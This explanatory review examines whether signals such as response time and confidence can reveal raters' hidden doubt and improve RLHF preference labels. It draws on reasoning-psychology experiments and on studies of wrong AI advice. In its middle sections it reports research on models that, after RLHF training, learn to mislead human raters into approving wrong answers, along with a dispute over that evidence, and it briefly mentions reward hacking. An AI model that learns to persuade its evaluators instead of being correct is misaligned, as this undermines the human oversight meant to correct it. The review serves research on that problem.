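# Recovering suppressed doubt from human raters to improve AI feedback labels

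## How human ratings train AI models, and how a rater's doubt gets lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called the *rater*, judges a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that raters approve of. Developers use RLHF mostly for work that no program can check, such as advice or explanation.

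Raters sometimes approve a wrong answer even though something about it seemed off while they were judging it, and the label records only their approval. *Suppressed doubt* is this unrecorded sense that an answer may be wrong. It may still leave traces, such as how long the rater took or how sure the rater felt. If it does, developers could use those traces to find bad labels.

### From a choice to a score

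Human feedback is usually collected as *preference labels*. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each record as the prompt, the two answers, and a label of 0 or 1, with no field for how sure the rater was.

Developers fit a *reward model* to these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

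P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 0.5 when their scores are equal, 0.73 when the first leads by one point, and 0.88 when it leads by two. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. Answer A is a fluent argument that it was, because 1900 is divisible by four. Answer B is one curt line saying that it was not, because century years must be divisible by 400. The rater vaguely remembers a rule about centuries but picks A because it reads well. If the reward model scored A at 0.5 and B at 1.5 before this label, it gave A a 27% chance of being picked. Training on the label changes each score in proportion to the model's error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. With a step size of one (far larger than in practice), A rises to 1.23, B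 falls to 0.77, and A's chance of being picked becomes 61%. The reward model now ranks the wrong answer first. The update would have been the same if the rater had felt certain.

With many raters per pair, some of the doubt would show up as disagreement. If 70 of 100 raters chose B, the best-fitting lead for B would be ln(70/30), or 0.85 points, which is suitably modest. But according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the standard pipeline assumes that one label per pair is enough.

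Once fitted, the reward model replaces the raters in scoring answers. The AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the AI model directly on the rated pairs. Both methods make the AI model more likely to produce answers like the ones raters chose.

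Wrong labels can do damage that is hard to notice. Wu randomly flipped a chosen share of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would catch. Yet the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, which is the actual training signal, halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences if the flips fell on the closest pairs, and 23% if they fell on the clearest ones. Raters presumably hesitate most on close pairs, so a method that repaired labels there would help more than one that repaired the same number elsewhere.

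### What is left for human raters

People now supply a smaller part of the training signal than they did in the early years of RLHF. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes a common division of labour. Automatic checks grade the tasks that allow them, such as code and logic, and an AI judge trained on curated preference pairs grades the rest. Automatic checks cover a limited range of tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of proofs, which a simple rule can't check because a correct proof can take too many forms.

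*GLM-5* (2026) combines three sources of reward because each fails differently. Rules are precise but narrow. Trained reward models give a steady signal, but the AI model can learn to exploit superficial patterns in it. AI judges are harder to exploit this way, but their judgements vary more. Expert human answers serve as reference points for style. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with an AI judge that uses written rubrics. This approach needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

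At least one leading laboratory still collects human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' jobs, before safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but gives no volumes. The human judgements that remain are probably on the tasks that are hardest to check. If a small set of them is used to calibrate an AI judge, one bad label may also have more effect than it did when it was one among a million.

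### Four ways to the same wrong label

Liu and colleagues report that studies have found noise in more than 20% of preference labels in many datasets. They name exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes, and model a rater as someone who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Random choices are a fairly harmless kind of error. If 90% of careful raters would prefer B, and a fifth of all labels are random, raters still choose B 82% of the time. The score gap shrinks, but B still ranks higher, and more labels make that clearer. The leap-year label is a worse kind of error, because a persuasive mistake misleads many raters in the same direction, and collecting more labels reinforces it.

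Any wrong answer that a rater accepts is a *missed error*. The label looks the same whichever of these things happened:

| What happened | In the leap-year case | Is there doubt to recover? |
|---|---|---|
| The rater noticed the error and approved anyway | Knows the rule, but likes A's fuller explanation | Yes, and the rater could name the fault if asked |
| The rater felt vague unease | Recalls something about centuries | Yes, though faint and hard to put into words |
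| The rater lacked the knowledge to judge | Never learned the rule, and knows it | In part: the uncertainty covers right and wrong answers alike |
| The rater noticed nothing | Believes that every fourth year is a leap year | No |

A rater who lacks knowledge of a topic may feel unsure about every pair on it, including those they happen to label correctly. Such doubt is a good reason to send the pair to an expert, but not to flip the label. A rater who does not realise how little they know has no doubt to recover, just like a rater who noticed nothing.

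Wu found some evidence that raters notice things without reporting them, in an experiment on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers online and then justified each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it their selection. Participants reported 9% of the 200 swaps. But 40% of participants showed some form of awareness, and nine people who had never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some written justifications also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen.

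This is only indirect evidence about doubt over AI answers. The study used a swapped page, not a factual error, and a questionnaire can lead people to recall a stronger suspicion than they had. Still, it suggests that people can notice a problem without objecting to it. Timing may not reveal this unspoken doubt, because the justifications for unreported swaps matched the genuine ones in length and in time taken.

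### Plausible wrong answers get approved

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked three academic raters to grade four chatbots over three rounds. In the first two rounds, the raters scored answers from 1 to 5 on a list of criteria and could add comments. In the third, the questions were built around things that do not exist, and the raters reported errors with a yes or no. The raters rewarded longer answers and more references, often regardless of the references' quality.

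Some of the raters' doubt shows in their written comments, which were sometimes negative even when their scores were positive. On a question about planning a train journey, one rater complained that the answer lacked a real train schedule and gave the lowest score for relevance. Another made much the same complaint but gave a middling score. The third gave the highest score without comment, and may have had no complaint. A dataset that kept only the scores would lose the second rater's complaint.

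The clearest missed error came in the third round, on a question about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini correctly stated that no such charter existed, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three raters reported the error, although they knew the purpose of the study. All three came from one institution and described their workload as overwhelming, so the study can't show how common these problems are. Negative comments are also not a reliable sign of error, because raters complained that some complete, correct answers were too brief.

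In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of the time with RLHF and had people judge their answers before and after training. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was right, with the model arguing for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose one. Raters who guessed would have approved about 50%. On the programming task, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

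Wen and colleagues also recorded raters' confidence. Raters put the chance that the answer was right at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. On the reading task, training increased the number of wrong answers that raters approved with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase came mainly at 75%, which the researchers guess is because programmers know that almost any code may hide a bug. Converting these replies to yes or no gives a 75% approval and a 100% approval the same label, even though only the rater who answered 75% reported any doubt that could be recovered. The bonus scheme discouraged answers of 50%, so the figures are not true probabilities.

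*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, has since disputed the explanation for these results. After examining the code, they found that the training program for the reading task cut the texts so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model was never given the text. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When the three reran the setting that used the general-purpose reward model, with the full texts restored and a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original pattern. The original team defended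 the limited information as part of the design.

That seriously weakens this experiment's support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna and his co-authors still consider the general risk plausible. They did not repeat the human study, and they dispute how the model became persuasive, not whether it persuaded the raters. Even before RLHF, the raters approved more than four in ten wrong answers on the reading task, although they had the full text.

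A later paper, *RLHS* (2025), examines delayed feedback as a remedy. It compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of the outcome. In a study with people in a marketplace setting, the model trained on immediate feedback scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction, but the hindsight-trained models did better on every measure in tests outside their training domain. Unlike detecting a rater's doubt, hindsight can expose errors that no rater could have suspected at the time.

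### Doubt signals and how to score them

A *doubt signal* is anything measurable that might reveal suppressed doubt. The obvious candidates are *response time* (from the appearance of the material to the choice), stated confidence, and rereading. Others include mouse movements, gaze, pupil size and brain activity. All of them can also have causes other than doubt. Long answers take longer to read. A slow choice may also reflect low *preference strength*, meaning the rater finds the two answers about equally good, which can happen when both are correct. The set-up can also make a signal uninformative. On the reading task of Wen and colleagues, raters used up their three minutes both before and after RLHF, so response time carried almost no information about doubt.

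The standard measure of such a signal is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. For example, suppose the signal is response time, and two wrong labels took 40 and 22 seconds while three right ones took 12, 18 and 30. The signal ranks the 40-second label as more doubtful than all three right ones, and the 22-second label as more doubtful than two of them. It therefore orders five of the six wrong-right pairs correctly, for an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

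A detector with a high AUC in one setting may perform much worse in another. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier team had reported an AUC of 0.993 for it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

A decent AUC doesn't justify correcting labels automatically. Suppose 20 labels in 100 are wrong. A signal with an AUC of roughly 0.74 might flag 12 of the wrong labels and 20 of the 80 correct ones. Sending those 32 pairs to a second rater could be well worth the money, but flipping all 32 labels would fix 12 and make 20 wrong.

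Recovering doubt can't help detect errors that raters didn't notice at all. If a signal has an AUC of 0.9 on half-noticed errors and 0.5, or chance, on unnoticed ones, and the two are equally common, its overall AUC is 0.7. A better sensor would not improve the result for unnoticed errors. How much doubt there is to recover therefore depends on how often people half notice their own errors. In reasoning experiments, people tend to be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, which suggests that this happens fairly often.

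## Reasoning experiments in which people give wrong answers with less confidence

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people who make a reasoning error notice it. Some think people give the first answer that comes to mind without noticing anything wrong. Others think people often sense a problem but give the tempting answer anyway, which would be a case of suppressed doubt.

A confidence rating alone doesn't show whether someone has doubts, because confidence varies with the person and the topic. A rating of 75% could mean doubt, or it could be a cautious person's usual reply. *Conflict-detection studies* address this problem by using pairs of nearly identical problems. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. In the other version,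 the bat costs $1, so 10 cents is correct.

Researchers call the trick version a *conflict problem* because the tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. They compare people's wrong answers to it with people's right answers to its twin. In both cases people are giving the tempting answer, so those who noticed nothing odd should answer equally fast and with equal confidence. Slower or less confident answers on the trick version suggest that people noticed something odd.

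### A base-rate problem, worked in full

Suppose a psychologist has written descriptions of 1,000 people, 995 women and 5 men, and draws one description at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and spends Friday nights out with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman?

Without the description, the odds are 995 to 5, or 199 to 1, that Jo is a woman. If a man is ten times as likely as a woman to fit the description, the odds fall to 199 to 10, which is still a 95% chance that Jo is a woman. "Man" is the better answer only if a man is more than 199 times as likely to fit the description, but most people answer "man".

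The twin has 995 men and 5 women but is otherwise identical. The description and the group sizes now both favour "man", with odds of 1,990 to 1 on the same assumption. Someone who ignored the group sizes would see no difference between the two versions.

The correct answer does depend on the description. If Jo had given birth to two children, "man" would be wrong whatever the group sizes. The experimenters therefore chose descriptions that people in a pilot study had found only moderately typical of one group.

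### Three experiments on confidence

When people think aloud while solving such problems, those who follow the stereotype hardly ever mention the group sizes, and their explanations give no hint of doubt. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) instead had people circle how confident they were in their answer after each problem, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

In the first experiment, 247 psychology students solved three conflict problems and three no-conflict problems like the ones about Jo. Each description appeared in a conflict problem for half the students and in a no-conflict problem for the other half. Students got 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the no-conflict problems right. Their confidence was about 10 points lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers counted only the wrong answers.

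Switching between the two kinds of problem might have taught students to pay attention to the numbers, so the team repeated the analysis using only each student's first problem. Students who got a conflict problem wrong were still less confident than students who had started with a no-conflict problem. Those who got it right were about as confident as the no-conflict group, which is encouraging for separating right answers from wrong ones, but there were few of them.

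The second experiment used the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone. Its 147 students read about Bill, who is punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. They then chose which was likelier, that he plays in a rock band or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band. The longer option can't be likelier, because every accountant in a rock band is a person in a rock band. Only 24% of students got such problems right. In the twin, the shorter option was that Bill is an accountant, and 96% got it right. Confidence was again about 10 points lower on the conflict version. In the first-problem analysis, the drop was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

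This twin is less closely matched than Jo's because it changes one of the options. Playing in a rock band and being an accountant who plays in a rock band both seem unlikely for Bill, whereas "accountant" alone is an easy choice. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) note in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* that other researchers have argued that people are less confident when the options seem similarly likely. The drop in confidence could then come partly from a weak preference between the options, rather than from a sense of having broken a rule.

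In the third experiment, De Neys and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to 109 pupils aged about 13 and 126 aged about 16. Both groups got most conflict problems wrong, but confidence fell by 10 points in the older group and by only 4 in the younger one. The researchers had predicted this difference because the ability to monitor one's own conflicting responses matures late, though they acknowledge that the younger pupils may have known less about probability.

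De Neys and colleagues took the results to mean that people sense the conflict but fail to suppress the tempting answer. They acknowledge that the results also fit a simpler account, in which people weigh the group sizes against the description and find the description more convincing. On both accounts the group sizes had some influence, so there was some doubt to record. But when asked again, raters might be more likely to change a label if they had failed to suppress a first impression than if they had weighed an objection and rejected it.

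### Response times depend on the kind of argument

A computer can record response time without interrupting people to ask how confident they are. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues, 2018) measured response time in two online studies with 95 and 96 people. Each person read 16 short arguments and judged whether each was valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People tend to accept conclusions they believe and reject ones they don't, so the researchers designed half of the arguments so that this tendency would lead to the wrong answer.

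The arguments came in four forms:

- *Modus ponens* applies a rule to a member of a group. All mammals can walk, and whales are mammals, so whales can walk. This is valid even though the conclusion is false, because the fault lies in the first premise.
- *Modus tollens* uses a rule to exclude something from a group. All mammals can walk, and whales can't, so whales aren't mammals. This is also valid.
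- *Affirmation of the consequent* runs a rule backwards. All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make humans flowers.
- *Denial of the antecedent* assumes that only the group named in a rule has the property. All plants need water, and rocks aren't plants, so rocks don't need water. This doesn't follow either. The same reasoning would show that planes can't fly, because all birds can fly and planes aren't birds.

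The pooled response times for the two studies were:

| Form | Wrong answers when belief misled | Right answers when belief helped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (valid) | 8.19 s | 5.98 s | +2.21 s |
| Modus tollens (valid) | 9.74 s | 6.58 s | +3.16 s |
| Affirmation of the consequent (invalid) | 5.64 s | 6.98 s | −1.34 s |
| Denial of the antecedent (invalid) | 8.57 s | 9.58 s | −1.01 s |

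On the valid forms, people were slower when they were wrong, as the theory predicts. This slowdown was at least as large on modus tollens, the harder valid form, as on modus ponens, although Brisson and colleagues had expected harder logic to weaken it. On the invalid forms, people were faster when they were wrong, which the researchers had not expected.

People may take longer over conclusions they find hard to believe, which would explain the whole table. The misleading version has an unbelievable conclusion (whales can walk) when the form is valid, but a believable one (roses are flowers) when the form is invalid. In the invalid forms, the unbelievable conclusion is in the matched version that isn't misleading.

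Brisson and colleagues tested whether believability explained their results by comparing valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions were equally believable. People took longer on unbelievable conclusions (10.1 seconds on average) than on believable ones (8.1 seconds), but they also took longer when logic and belief disagreed (9.39 seconds) than when they agreed (8.83 seconds). The researchers concluded that believability was not the explanation. However, the remaining effect was only about half a second, and this check included all the participants, even those who had answered correctly, so it is weaker evidence about errors than the original comparison was meant to be.

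### A sense of logic, or competing hunches?

People are quick and sure when they wrongly accept the argument about roses, and Kosourikhina and Handley suggest this is because nothing about it strikes them as odd. The conclusion is true, and the argument looks like a good one.

Researchers tested how people react to the form of an argument alone by giving students arguments built from nonsense words and a limit of seven seconds. Students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones in the first experiment, and 63% and 62% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers attribute students' tendency to accept invalid arguments under time pressure to *matching*, a habit of accepting a conclusion when its terms repeat those of the premises in the same positive or negative form.

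If that is right, researchers have been looking for doubt in the wrong version of the invalid arguments. The argument about roses passes both the belief test and the matching test, so people accept it without hesitation. The argument that humans are flowers passes the matching test but fails the belief test because its conclusion is absurd. People who correctly reject it have to overrule one hunch with another, which makes them less sure.

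The confidence ratings fit this account. In the first experiment, which had 94 students after exclusions, people were about 9 points less confident in wrong answers on the valid forms than in right answers to the twins. On the invalid forms, they were about 10 points more confident in their wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 151 students, confidence in wrong answers was 8 points lower on the valid forms and 6 points higher on the invalid forms. Kosourikhina and Handley also dispute the believability check of Brisson and colleagues. Once they accounted for people's answers and the believability of the conclusion, validity had little consistent effect on speed or confidence.

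The results challenge the idea, which De Neys had long defended, that people have *logical intuitions*, or quick, effortless hunches that agree with the rules of logic or probability. In this view, people feel doubt because a correct hunch competes with the tempting one. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives two main reasons to think that correct hunches exist. First, people remain sensitive to conflict when they have to answer under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, which leaves little room for careful thought. Second, when researchers ask for a hurried first answer and then a considered one, people who end up right were often right the first time.

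These findings are hard to reconcile with the older view that correct answers to trick problems always need slow deliberation. They don't show that the hunches come from a grasp of logic, since matching also gives the correct answer on valid arguments. De Neys cites some studies that failed to find sensitivity to conflict, and accepts that no deadline can rule out deliberation. Roman Feiman, a psychologist at Brown University, raises a more basic objection in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, arguing that seeing one mental process interfere with another reveals little about how either works alone. A slow wrong answer doesn't show that the person could have found the right one without the distraction.

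The two sides have since come to disagree less. In De Neys's newer account, a problem can prompt several hunches, and people start to deliberate when the hunches together leave them uncertain enough. None of the hunches has to be logical. Kosourikhina and Handley say their results fit this account.

This dispute affects which AI feedback labels a doubt signal would pick out. If raters sense the correct answer, they would feel doubt mainly about their errors. If they have competing hunches instead, doubt would arise wherever two impressions conflict, and a true but surprising answer could cause more of it than a fluent falsehood. In the leap-year example, a rater who half remembers a rule about centuries has two competing impressions, but one who remembers no such rule and finds the fluent argument convincing has only one and would quickly approve the wrong answer. If that second rater then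 slowed down over a correct but odd-sounding answer in the next pair, a system that sorted labels by doubt would query the label for that pair rather than the earlier, mistaken one.

### Three signals from the same people

If doubt is real, different measures of it should broadly agree. In *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured 63 Chinese students' response times, their confidence, and how long they took to enter the confidence rating. The problems resembled the one about Jo, but the groups were closer in size, such as 700 nurses and 300 writers. Each problem appeared in stages, and the clock started only when the description and the question came up, so the response times included less reading.

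Students followed the stereotype on 90% of the conflict problems. They took longer to give these answers than to answer no-conflict problems (4.99 seconds versus 3.58) and were less confident in them (78% versus 87%). They also took longer to enter their confidence ratings (2.07 seconds versus 1.64).

The researchers then calculated the size of each effect for each student and correlated the results. Students who slowed down more when answering also tended to lose more confidence, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.60 between answering time and the time taken to rate confidence, and 0.31 between confidence and rating time. Yang and colleagues describe the three measures as strongly related, but a correlation of 0.42 means that differences in one measure account for only about 18% of the differences in the other. The correlation between the two timings may also partly reflect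 general slowness, because slower people tend to have larger gaps on any timing.

Confidence and response time diverged more clearly in Kosourikhina and Handley's first experiment. On the valid forms, people were less confident when they were wrong, but their response time did not reliably change. A developer who recorded only response time would have missed whatever doubt those people had. Combining signals that partly disagree might predict errors better than using one alone, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

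Another problem with milder group sizes is that the stereotyped answer may be right. If a creative person is drawn from 700 nurses and 300 writers, and creativity is ten times as common among writers, the odds are 30 to 7 that the person is a writer, or 81%. With 700 writers and 300 nurses, the chance rises to 96%. An ideal reasoner would answer "writer" both times and be less confident the first time, without making a mistake. The students' confidence of 78% and 87% shows a similar pattern.

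Yang and colleagues accept that the correct answer is open to dispute here, and use neutral names for the two answers. Their results show that people give some weight to group sizes even when their answers seem to ignore them, but not that people notice errors.

### Less confident, but still confident

The students in that study were 78% sure of wrong answers that the experimenters had designed to be tempting. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) argues that people who knew something was wrong would not be this confident. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three trick puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. In four studies, people answered these or similar problems and rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

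Mata's main innovation was to include questions that have no tempting wrong answer but that people still sometimes get wrong. Earlier studies had compared the puzzles with versions without the trick, which almost everyone gets right, so there were few ordinary errors to compare with errors on the puzzles. In the first study, 59 students answered the puzzles and a general-knowledge quiz of about the same difficulty. Their average confidence was 8.5 when they got a puzzle right and 6.8 when they got it wrong, compared with 7.1 and 4.4 on the quiz. Students were therefore about as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to the quiz. A second study, with 90 students and a longer quiz, gave the same result.

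The third study replaced the quiz with sums that have no obvious quick answer, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when it and a cake cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. The fourth used matched twins, with 139 students and a wider range of problems. In both studies, confidence in wrong answers to the trick problems averaged 6.3, well above the midpoint of 5. In the fourth, confidence in right answers to the trick problems averaged only 6.9. Confidence in wrong answers to the twins, which were rare, averaged 4.2. People could usually tell when they had made an ordinary mistake, but were much worse at noticing one when a tempting answer had misled them.

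Mata concludes that there is "a long way from conflict sensitivity to error awareness". People who realised they were wrong should have low confidence, not merely lower confidence than on another problem.

De Neys and colleagues had partly answered this in 2011, when they wrote that overall confidence varies for many reasons and that being in doubt doesn't mean believing the other answer is better. That is a fair defence of their claim, and a doubt signal can also be useful when people don't know they are wrong. If wrong labels averaged 85% confidence and right ones 95%, the difference could still help to rank them. Mata's results are more worrying because confidence separates right from wrong least well when the wrong answer is tempting, and tempting wrong answers are the ones that mislead many raters in the same direction.

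Mata describes earlier work in which people became much less confident in a wrong answer after seeing the correct one as a possible alternative. In a preference comparison, the better answer is already on the screen, so raters who read both answers properly might feel more doubt about a wrong choice than people solving puzzles do.

### From an average drop to a single wrong label

A small difference between averages can be very reliable and still be of little use for judging any one answer. Averaging over hundreds of people largely cancels out chance variation, which remains in one person's rating of a single answer.

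In the third experiment of De Neys and colleagues, confidence ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped considerably. Among the 16-year-olds whose first base-rate problem was a conflict problem, the 22 who got it wrong had an average confidence of 67%. The 28 who started with a no-conflict problem averaged 82%. The gap was 15 points, but the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of about 19. If the ratings followed a bell curve, flagging every answer given with less than 70% confidence would flag 56% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones.

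The same method gives rough AUCs for the other experiments that published averages and spreads:

| Comparison | Signal | Rough AUC |
|---|---|---|
| De Neys and colleagues, base-rate problem, age 16 | Confidence | 0.71 |
| De Neys and colleagues, base-rate problem, age 13 | Confidence | 0.49 |
| De Neys and colleagues, conjunction problem, age 16 | Confidence | 0.66 |
| Brisson and colleagues, two valid forms | Response time | 0.59 and 0.60 |
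| Brisson and colleagues, two invalid forms | Response time | 0.43 and 0.46 |
| Mata, trick problems in four studies | Confidence | 0.61 to 0.75 |
| Mata, general knowledge in two studies | Confidence | 0.85 and 0.92 |

These figures are approximate. Response times don't follow a bell curve, because a few very slow answers stretch the upper end. The spreads Mata reports, and some of the others, describe each person's average over several answers. Single answers vary more, so their true AUCs are probably closer to 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means right answers looked more doubtful than wrong ones.

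Most of the figures also come from comparing wrong answers on trick problems with right answers on problems without a trick. Developers would need to make a harder comparison, between wrong and right labels on equally difficult material, where raters who chose correctly may also have hesitated. Of these studies, Mata's make that harder comparison most directly, with an AUC of at most 0.75 on the trick problems.

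Rating work also lacks the matched control version of each item that makes the laboratory comparison possible. Suppose one rater is usually 95% confident and drops to 85% when something seems off, while another is usually 75% confident. A cut-off at 80% would flag most of the second rater's labels and miss the first rater's doubt. Comparing each rater with their own average would fix that, and adjusting response times for answer length would remove another source of error. But neither step shows how confident or how fast the rater would have been on the same answer without its mistake. Someone would have to find the mistake to produce that version, and then there would be no need to infer it from the rater's doubt.

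Developers could test whether a signal works for a given group of raters and a given kind of error. They could plant some answers with known errors among the real work, give corrected versions to other raters, and measure how much confidence drops. The test would not identify the wrong labels in the rest of the work, and its result might not carry over to subtler mistakes or hold for every rater. Yang and colleagues point to several studies in which people showed the effect on average but some individuals did not.

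Finally, participants in these experiments answered short puzzles themselves, whereas a rater reads a finished answer, often a long and fluent one. Reading it may change how confident the rater feels before any doubt forms.

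## Experiments in which wrong AI advice raises confidence

People who solve trick puzzles alone tend to be a little less confident when they get one wrong. In several recent experiments, people solved such puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes, or nearly always, wrong. They often adopted its wrong answers, and on average they were more confident than people without an assistant.

The rise in average confidence could make doubt harder to recover from raters, who, like the participants in these experiments, see an AI answer. But it doesn't show that the doubt has gone, because confidence might have risen by the same amount for right and wrong answers, leaving any difference between them unchanged.

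### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total. Each person typed answers to seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most had the option of consulting a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

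In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 could use the chatbot. They got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Compared with working alone, those are changes of +25 and −14 points, although the paper's abstract gives the second as −15. Both figures include trials on which people never opened the chat, which made up nearly half of the total.

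Shaw and Nave report that people followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three. The overall figure is lower largely because some people in the third experiment earned money for right answers and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. Those people followed wrong advice only about 58% of the time. The 79.8% and 73.2% figures exclude trials on which people didn't consult the chatbot. When those trials are included, people in the first experiment asked for and followed wrong advice on about 42% of the trials where it was available.

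Four out of five people followed the chatbot's wrong advice, but not all of them were persuaded by it. The wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of the followers would have given the same answer without help. The fall in accuracy, a much smaller figure at 14 points, is a better measure of the harm.

At the end of the first experiment, each person gave a single rating of their confidence in all their answers. Confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. It rose by nearly 12 points, while accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, rose by about 5 points.

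People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. Confidence was an estimated 1.1 points lower for each extra puzzle with wrong advice, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6. Over seven puzzles, the drop could be as large as 20 points, so people may have noticed nothing or quite a lot.

### Time limits, money and feedback

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for participants with unlimited time. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But time-limited participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 12.1% of the puzzles right when it was wrong.

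In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often than the control group did (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

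Because this experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which of them mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback matters a great deal. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

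Raters can seldom get such feedback on the answers that are hardest to check, because nobody has yet established which answers are right.

### "I don't know" almost disappears

A person who declines to answer leaves a record of their doubt. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this their main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

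The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The researchers chose details that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. For the pirate ship, it named a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, when the answer was a sea monster or a griffin. People could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty, and the researchers counted both as declining to answer.

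In the first four experiments, the AI groups could choose whether to ask for advice. In the last, Study 4, advice appeared automatically beside every question. Some groups in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
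|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

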